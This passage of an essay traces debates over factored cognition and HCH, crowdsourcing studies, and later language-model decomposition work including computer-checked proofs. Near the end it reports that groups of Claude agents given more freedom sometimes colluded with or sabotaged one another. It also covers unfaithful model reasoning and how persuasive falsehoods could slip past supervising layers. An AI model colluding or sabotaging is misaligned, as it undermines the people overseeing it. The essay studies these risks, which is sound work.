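Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who had worked on many engineering teams, had a more specific objection. He agreed that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could. But in his experience, team members had to explain things to each other constantly, until everyone understood much of everyone else's work. A short description of one component always leaves something out, and the missing detail may matter for another component.

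At his previous job, Byrnes often worked on the algorithms, the lasers and the programmable chips of the same project. He wasn't the best person for each task, but sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was to change the algorithm. Sometimes the team discovered that the users' requirements weren't quite what everyone had thought. Someone in an isolated workspace who has to answer "How can we make this laser more stable?" has no reason to suggest changing the algorithm or rechecking the requirements.

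Byrnes thought that such a project would collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it. This is plausible because going from a team of ten to a team of 100 raises the number of colleagues each person has to keep up with from nine to 99. Each person also has only a tenth of the time, so the time available per colleague falls by a factor of 110. A hierarchy avoids this by letting people communicate only with those directly above and below them, but then the laser specialist may never hear about the algorithm.

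Shared goals don't solve this problem, because a copy that wants to help still knows nothing about the project except what is in its workspace. Copies do have one advantage over human specialists. If the model understands both lasers and algorithms, every copy does too, and needs to be told only about the project. This might make the problem much smaller, but it wouldn't remove it, because the details of the project caused Byrnes's team to change its plans.

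Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of posts on the theory of factored cognition, had a similar doubt about learning. As people learn more about a problem, they get better at splitting it up and improve the concepts they think with. HCH has difficulty doing either, because each person starts again with a new question. Shah was not convinced, partly because he saw no reason HCH shouldn't use brute force. If nobody has a hunch about which of a million ideas will help, a large enough tree can try them all, though an experiment with a few dozen participants can't test this.

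In the comments under *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Ben Goldhaber argued that people who work alone also lose context when they leave a project for a week. But people who return to their own notes usually remember much more than they wrote down, whereas the next participant in a tree has only the notes.

### Persuasive messages in a large tree

Wentworth's most unusual worry was that a large tree might select for persuasive falsehoods. Someone near the bottom might ignore their subquestion and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message were compelling, each person above them would pass it on. An exponentially large tree would produce many such messages, and those that reached the top would be the ones people found hardest to ignore, whether or not they were true.

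A tree with 20 levels and two subquestions per person has about a million people. A claim from the bottom is believed at the top only if it convinces all 19 people above it. If an ordinary false claim convinces each of them half the time, it gets through about once in 524,000 attempts. A claim that convinces each of them nine times out of ten gets through about 14 per cent of the time, or some 70,000 times as often. This can happen even if everyone is honest. Wentworth thought it would be made worse by people's habit of leaving out evidence against their own answers, since that makes their claims more convincing.

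The same process could also favour the truth, if true claims convince people more often than false ones. That depends on how well each person can check what they receive. One reader suggested giving the participants a laboratory so they could test many of the subanswers. Wentworth said this would make him considerably more optimistic. Another reader proposed spending 90 or even 99 per cent of the tree's effort on supervision, incentives and training, more than any human organisation could spare. Wentworth objected that the tree would have to do that work itself, and that the work seemed about as hard as solving alignment.

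Shah thought selection effects of this kind could be a major problem, but he knew of no strong evidence from real organisations that they alone make teams useless. Ought's experiments could hardly have provided such evidence, because each malicious expert was one person trying to invent falsehoods that would persuade a handful of judges. Wentworth's argument depends on the most persuasive messages surviving out of a vast number.

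### What crowd workers could and couldn't do

Researchers who study crowd work had been dividing complex tasks among strangers for years before Ought began. In 2011, Aniket Kittur and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University presented CrowdForge, a system that splits large tasks into small jobs on Mechanical Turk. The designer fixes the order of the stages, but the workers can decide some of the content. To produce an encyclopedia article about New York City, one worker wrote an outline, others each found one fact for a heading, and still others turned the facts into paragraphs, which the system then joined.

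The five articles cost an average of $3.26 and took 36 jobs each. Kittur and colleagues also paid eight people $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. Other workers rated the group articles 4.01 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.75 for those written alone and 3.95 for the entry in the Simple English Wikipedia. The group articles were also longer and more consistent in quality, although a poor outline badly hurt one of them.

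This was a success for splitting up work among strangers, but the task was easy to split. A section on the city's history hardly depends on the section about its transport, so it did little harm that nobody had the whole article in mind. The comparison also favoured the group, since an individual paid three dollars for an article has little reason to spend hours on it. In another test, workers jointly produced a table comparing family cars for $3.70, while no individual would complete one even for more money. That result reflects the willingness of individuals on Mechanical Turk more than their ability.

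Kittur and colleagues then tried a task they expected to be much harder. With help from two professional journalists, they had workers turn a scientific paper about popularity in an artificial music market into parts of a newspaper article. This took 31 kinds of subtask, 262 contributions from workers and about $100. The researchers had to revise the stages repeatedly. For example, workers who received the whole paper couldn't pick out its most important point, but they could work from the abstract and an example of a good opening.

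Four reviewers rated 16 of the openings, and the best scored 6.25 out of 7. But none of the openings or descriptions mentioned the important finding that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular. The paper's author said that many professional reporters had missed it too, so splitting up the work may not have caused the omission. Kittur and colleagues acknowledged that their approach assumes the pieces are fairly small and independent, which isn't true of all work.

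Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, examined why this approach has trouble with more complex projects by studying online teams that followed workflows to build web applications. The workflows helped the teams coordinate, but often prevented workers from changing the plan when they learned something new. Retelny and colleagues argued that complex work always requires such changes, so a better workflow might not solve the problem.

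Structured teamwork can still be very productive when the pieces are larger. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014) describes software that assigns paid experts to a sequence of linked tasks and manages the handovers. These teams designed prototypes, developed courses and made animated films in half the work time of self-managed teams. But each expert took on a substantial job that matched their skills, rather than a question to answer in 90 seconds. Some of the same researchers later built "flash organizations", whose structure could change during a project.

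HCH is more flexible than CrowdForge because each person chooses their own subquestions and can ask new ones after reading the answers. But it is less flexible than a real team. Someone who discovers that the whole plan is mistaken can report this only in an answer to the person above, who may not know enough about the plan to understand why it matters. Each level would then have to pass the message up until it reached the person who could change the plan. So the crowd-work studies support Byrnes's objection more than Wentworth's general pessimism about groups.

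Developers of language-model software have since adopted many of these techniques. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam et al., 2023) surveyed 107 papers on crowdsourcing and LLM chaining, and observed that splitting a task into a chain of model calls handles a model's errors much as crowdsourcing workflows handle people's errors.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

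Most of these critics doubted that a tree of people could solve hard problems. In March 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that a tree able to solve problems far beyond its members' abilities would still do what they wanted.

Yudkowsky imagined agents who each live for one day. They start with only arithmetic but are clever enough to learn algebra by evening. He asked how a series of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that uses information about how quickly slopes change. He chose this example because he knew of no simple metaphor that would explain it to someone without a real understanding of calculus, which none of the agents has time to acquire.

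The agents could still produce the method by following rules, as a computer does. But then they would be like the man in John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, who answers questions in Chinese by following instructions without understanding a word. Because he doesn't know what the messages mean, he can't use them to order the food he likes. Yudkowsky argued that kind and honest agents likewise can't make a system kind and honest if they don't understand what it is doing.

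Workspaces that can carry out any computation can also run a harmful program that none of the participants understands. Their generality therefore supports the claim that a tree can be capable, but not that it is safe. To meet Yudkowsky's objection, the tree's members would have to be able to judge whether the steps they use to solve the problem serve the purpose they care about.

Christiano answered that he had never assumed a system is aligned whenever its parts are. He thought systems become misaligned because something in them optimises for the wrong result. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding such optimisation, and repeat the process. He agreed that if well-meaning agents ended up running a harmful optimiser, the original problem would remain. He also thought people would eventually reach good enough answers to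 the questions that matter, even if each person had only a short time.

Christiano thought the obvious way to change Yudkowsky's mind was to run the experiment. The machine learning of 2018 was far from able to invent new algorithms, as the literal example required, so he hoped they could find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and test those. But first he needed to know more precisely what Yudkowsky expected to fail. Christiano could think of tasks that seemed harder to him than Hessian-free optimisation, but he didn't know whether Yudkowsky would agree.

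A suitable test would need a problem that depends on a concept no participant could learn in the time available. It would also have to check whether the participants could recognise a harmful solution, which takes more than reaching the right answer. Ought's SAT questions and film reviews didn't demand new concepts. The physics debates came closer because the judges didn't understand the subject, but obfuscated arguments became a problem before anyone had shown that judges could be reliable.

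### What a small failure can show

Experiments with people could test some of these disagreements. To test Shah's point about training, researchers could let a team practise a method for several months, then compare its performance on new problems with that of an equally skilled team whose members had just met. To test Byrnes's objection, they could give the same design project to groups of ten people with ten hours each and groups of 100 people with one hour each. If the larger groups did as well, he would have to revise his account. If researchers paid everyone for the group's result and the coordination problems remained, conflicting interests would be a poor explanation for them.

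No such experiment could show what happens in a tree of 10³⁰ copies, how persuasive messages spread among billions of answers, or whether brute force makes up for a lack of insight. Supporters of HCH can always say that a larger tree might have succeeded. Wentworth is right that this makes the idea hard to refute, and he prefers evidence from existing organisations, which is free and far more plentiful. But that evidence comes from systems that differ from HCH in the ways Shah and Wei Dai described, so more of it wouldn't show whether those differences matter.

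The relay also doesn't help decide between Wentworth's and Shah's views, because both expected it to go badly. Wentworth recalls asking Christiano in the summer of 2019 what he would do when Ought's experiments failed, and says Christiano planned to return to more foundational research. Wentworth later largely credited the experiments for this change of direction. Christiano's own account of why he left OpenAI doesn't mention them.

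Shah thought that Ought chose challenging tasks because a success would help build a case for safety, not because a failure would refute the idea. A reader asked him whether iterated amplification could work even if a group of people never managed to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read, and he said yes. He didn't expect a small group to solve such an exercise without additional tricks, and he doubted that Ought expected it either. From early on, Ought had discussed ways to get larger trees, such as reusing earlier answers or letting software do some of the splitting.

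A rough calculation shows how much this choice matters. Suppose someone starts out thinking that factored cognition has a 50 per cent chance of being workable. Bayes' rule gives the chance after a failed test:

P(workable | failure) = P(failure | workable) × P(workable) ÷ P(failure)

The table applies this rule to two invented tests. A small group would probably fail the hard test even if the idea is workable, while a workable idea should nearly always pass the easy one.

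| Test | Chance of success if workable | Chance of success if unworkable | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |
| Easy | 90% | 40% | 69% | 14% |

Failing the hard test lowers the estimate by only two percentage points, although a success would have been very strong evidence. To find out whether the idea is wrong, a researcher should use the easy test with skilled participants who have practised. The arithmetic arguments that Ought suggested in January 2020 might have served this purpose, but Ought never reported such an experiment.

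## Splitting long tasks among capable language models

By 2023, language models could write subquestions, answer them and combine the answers, work that Ought had paid people to do. A developer could also run thousands of copies of a model at once. Researchers have since split far longer tasks than any attempted in the experiments with people. They succeeded most clearly where each piece had a definite answer that a computer could check. Few of the questions Ought cared about could be split into pieces of that kind.

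### Subquestions in separate contexts

A language model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. If a user suggests that the answer is B, the model may answer B and give a justification that never mentions the suggestion. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether factored cognition brings the stated reasoning closer to the reasoning that produced the answer.

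Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. One question was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. With *chain of thought*, the model reasons step by step in a single text. With *factored decomposition*, it writes subquestions, such as how many members each band had, and separate calls to the model answer them without access to the original question. The model can then update its list of subquestions and repeat the process. A final call gets the question and all the subanswers and picks an option. They also tried an intermediate method, in which the model writes and answers subquestions in a single text.

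| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed when the reasoning contained planted mistakes | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contained a misleading hint | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

Planting mistakes in the model's chain of thought changed its answer only about one time in ten, so someone checking those steps would have been checking something that hardly affected the answer. Using separate contexts made the answer depend more on the steps, but this doesn't show that the steps were right.

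Isolation helped most with misleading hints, because a copy that never sees the hint can't follow it. Subquestions without isolation didn't help at all. Isolation had caused Ought's participants a lot of trouble. Here it measurably improved safety, but it lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain of thought. The researchers also had to revise the worked examples in the prompt, partly because the model kept writing subquestions that nobody could answer without the original question.

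### A relay with a million turns

Even a model that gets 999 out of 1,000 steps right will almost certainly fail at a task with a million steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The leading models of the time could usually write out the solution for five or six disks, at most 63 moves, but failed with a few more.

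Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. Each call received the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Ought's programming relay worked the same way, but with much longer turns. The programmers' notes kept getting longer, whereas the position of 20 disks always takes up the same small amount of text and contains everything that matters to the next worker.

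To catch mistakes, several calls voted on each move until one answer was *k* votes ahead. Suppose each call is right with probability *p* and, in the worst case, all the wrong calls agree with one another. The chance that the vote gives the right move is then:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

The table shows what this means for the 20-disk puzzle if each call is wrong once in 1,000 times.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance of a perfect solution |
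|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | practically none |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes. They also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these usually came from faulty reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten. The system solved the whole puzzle without an error, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

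Errors had compounded in Ought's trees too. The formula shows that voting can prevent this only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If *p* is only 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a right answer to 23 per cent. The mistakes also have to vary from call to call. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves, it got none of them wrong both times. Extra votes would have helped Ought's film-review judges less, because one misleading quotation could fool them all.

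Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided that each piece should be one move. They say they tested whether models can carry out a plan and left planning for later. In a preliminary experiment, other copies of the model proposed ways to split up the multiplication of large numbers and voted on the proposals. The researchers call the results promising.

### Models that call themselves

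Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model decide how to split a long input. Their program stores the input outside the model, and the model writes code to look through it, divide it and call itself on the parts. For example, if asked which pump failed most often in ten years of maintenance records, the model might search for the word "pump", give each year's matches to a copy of itself and add up the counts, without anyone telling it to split the records by year.

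Recursion worked on inputs more than ten times as long as the model could read at once. Across four kinds of long task, GPT-5 with recursion scored a median of 26 per cent higher than when it repeatedly condensed its input, and 13 per cent higher than Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It did 130 per cent better than another agent that could also call helpers, so access to helpers can't fully explain the gains. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the smaller GPT-5-mini with recursion outperformed GPT-5 without it on difficult long inputs, and cost less per question.

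This is progress, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 had done badly whenever they had to choose the split themselves. Some later designs come even closer to HCH. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a model gives each subproblem to a copy of itself, which sees only the new context created for it and returns only its answer. Ought's software gave its participants almost exactly this kind of workspace.

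Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, with eight billion parameters, to work recursively, which improved its results by a median of 28 per cent. The trained model still needed to call copies of itself, so this training was not distillation.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 29,500 pieces

The largest trees so far are formal proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 129 pages in 1995. Dozens of copies of Claude rewrote a simplified version of his proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. They took 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

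The agents' first attempts failed. They lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, although they were copies of one model with one goal. This supports John Wentworth's claim that people who want the same thing still have coordination problems. Anthropic then moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory that helped build it, describes as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and others could look up which pieces were ready to prove. This solution supports Rohin Shah's expectation that copies could all adopt a good method once somebody had found it.

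A much simpler theorem shows how this works. To prove that n² + n is always even, an agent might split it into three statements:

1. n² + n equals n × (n + 1).
2. One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even.
3. A product is even if one of its factors is even.

Three agents can prove these separately, and a fourth can write a Lean proof that the three results together imply the theorem. The agent working on consecutive numbers doesn't need to know what its result is for.

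People did little of the task splitting in September. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher in charge, gave occasional instructions about which major result to finish first. The agents followed an overall route from Wiles and later mathematicians, but had to find thousands of smaller steps that a published proof leaves out. They also tried to avoid wasting work on false statements. In a reasoning extract that Anthropic released, Claude checks by hand whether a proposed statement about a particular curve is true.

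*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run, in which 1,000 agents using an early version of that model proved the theorem in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher's directions. One lead agent was told to divide the work among the other 999, and the agents tracked tasks in an ordinary shared database. They wrote about a third as much text as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long.

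However, the second team started with 47 lemmas that the first team had proved and a list of 59 intermediate milestones. It also had a newer model, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Some of the speed came from using more agents. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours put in 28,700 agent-hours, more than a hundred agents would have put in over 11 days.

In October, the company Axiom Math finished formalizing an even larger proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians had written the original proof in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, includes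 the proof and the initial plan that the staff gave the agents.

### What the proof checker supplies

Ought's participants could misunderstand a subquestion because they didn't know the larger problem. A Lean statement keeps its meaning without that context because it refers to exact definitions that every worker can look up. Ought's film-review judges also sometimes overlooked a gap between the subclaims and the conclusion. Lean prevents this by accepting a split only if an agent has proved that the pieces imply the whole.

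Errors don't compound if every step is checked with certainty. If each of the 29,500 theorems had a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be about one in seven trillion. Lean checks every one, so agents can make any number of failed attempts without adding a mistake to the proof. People had checked the published arguments about the simple groups, but Axiom still found 34 noteworthy problems in them, including one that the agents had to avoid by taking a different route.

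A proof checker also puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. In the physics debates, a claim stood unless the opponent could find its flaw, so the dishonest side could win with an obfuscated argument. In Lean, an agent that says a huge number has no factor in some range gets no credit until it supplies a proof, and if the claim is false, no proof exists. Barnes and Christiano had already classed conclusions with a complete proof of manageable length as cases that people could supervise. Both of these theorems fit that description, although few people in 2020 would have called 43 million lines manageable.

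The workers don't have to be trustworthy or skilled. *Prove2Me* (2026) invites contributions from people who know neither Lean nor the mathematics and who let their own AI agents do the work. Ought had hoped that people with no knowledge of a field could one day check experts' arguments, but here a computer does the checking.

People still have to check that the final statement means what they think it means. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of mathematics that AI has translated into Lean, warns that a person must check whether each formal statement matches the original. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. For Fermat's theorem, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library. The thousands of statements in between don't need this check, because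 even if one of them doesn't mean what its author intended, the proof is sound as long as that statement is true and helps to imply the next one.

Software is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a matter of opinion. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. The compiler has 100,000 lines, cost $20,000 and can build the Linux kernel. Building the kernel is a demanding test, but a compiler that passes it may still contain errors.

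### Judging research proposals

Most of the decisions Christiano had in mind can't be checked mechanically, the way Lean checks a proof. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied one of them, the choice between two proposals for AI safety research. No one can look up which project is better, so the paper had to use experienced researchers' opinions as the right answers.

Four researchers scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues estimated that the researchers agreed on only 53 per cent of comparisons before the discussions. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68 per cent among judgements the researchers felt strongly confident about. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals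 whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77 per cent.

Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, chose the researchers' favourite in 60 per cent of the pairs. With so few pairs, that figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The model agreed with the researchers on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it agreed on only about four of the other 18. When both proposals answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how closely each one answered it.

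If a model's mistakes were independent, the voting rule from the Hanoi puzzle would help here too. Requiring a five-vote lead would raise accuracy from 60 to 88 per cent. But a model that overvalues close answers to the question will probably do so every time, so all its copies will vote the same way.

Baig and colleagues had the model compare whole proposals, so their results don't show that it would fail if the judgement were split into smaller questions. It is hard to see what those questions would be, though. A judge could ask whether an experiment is feasible, whether it could change anyone's mind, and whether the topic matters, but each of these is also a matter of opinion, and someone would then have to weigh the answers. *rTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness. AI agents that proposed inexpensive experiments based on new papers were worse at judging their own proposals than at coming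 up with them.

### How close these systems are to HCH

| System | What each worker sees | Who chooses the split | How the workers learned | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | One question and the answers to its subquestions | The person or model answering | By imitating a person with helpers | Capability that people can trust |
| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | One subquestion, except in the calls that split and combine | The model, after worked examples | General training, including human ratings of whole answers | Reasoning that people can check |
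| Meyerson and colleagues | The strategy, the disks and the last move | The researchers | General training only | Reliability over many steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | Part of a long input | The model | General training, plus practice at recursion for one small model | Capability |
| Anthropic, Fermat's theorem | A statement, along with shared plans and notes | Mathematicians at the top, agents below | General training only | A proof that a computer can check |

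The Fermat agents were less isolated than people in HCH because they could read one another's notes. They also started with far more knowledge than Ought's participants. Stuhlmüller had worried that someone with fifteen minutes couldn't replace the concepts a reader acquires by working through a textbook. A model has already learned those concepts in training, so a short turn limits it much less. For the same reason, the Fermat proof doesn't answer Eliezer Yudkowsky's question about what agents could achieve if no single agent had time to learn calculus.

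All these results concern the modest form of the decomposition claim, that a team of copies can do better than one copy. Teams clearly do better on formal proofs, very long inputs and the million-move puzzle, but a single chain of thought was more accurate on the short questions that Radhakrishnan and colleagues used. The imitation claim remains untested at this scale, because none of these projects trained a model on the team's final answers and then used that model as the next helper.

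These experiments also provide little evidence about whether a team of well-meaning copies stays well-meaning. Meyerson and colleagues argue that tiny steps make a system safer because each worker sees and controls very little, so it would be hard for the workers to conspire, but their puzzle gave the workers no reason to try. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of Claude agents with more freedom sometimes colluded or sabotaged one another. Anthropic observed that agents cooperate well when they treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, which is the only way HCH would use them. They cooperate much less well as long-lasting colleagues with their own goals.

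### Competition from end-to-end training

Iterated amplification was meant to take models beyond human ability on tasks whose results nobody could score, but developers found plenty of valuable tasks that they could score. For example, a computer can check the answer to a maths problem or run tests on a program. Developers can then reward a model for the final result and let it learn which steps help, without writing rules for splitting the problem or paying people to demonstrate the steps.

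End-to-end training also avoids the drawbacks of isolation, since a model that reasons in one long text can use all its earlier work. Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave up 4.2 points of accuracy for more faithful reasoning, but a developer who only wants right answers has no reason to make that trade. Ought's researchers had feared this competition from end-to-end training when they built Elicit.

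Better models also need less help organising their work. The September team needed software designed for splitting proofs, while the later team managed with a database and a short prompt. Splitting tasks is still useful and sometimes saves money. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that their small model saved thousands of dollars on the Hanoi puzzle compared with the other commercial models they considered. But splitting is now one technique among many, and a developer or the model itself can use it when it improves the result, without first solving the general problem of factored cognition.

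This doesn't help with a city's transit plan, whose score comes ten years too late, or with a research proposal that may never get one. Skill at tasks with clear results doesn't automatically carry over to such decisions. When Baig and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two were among the best models at long practical tasks, but both did little better than chance at choosing between research proposals.
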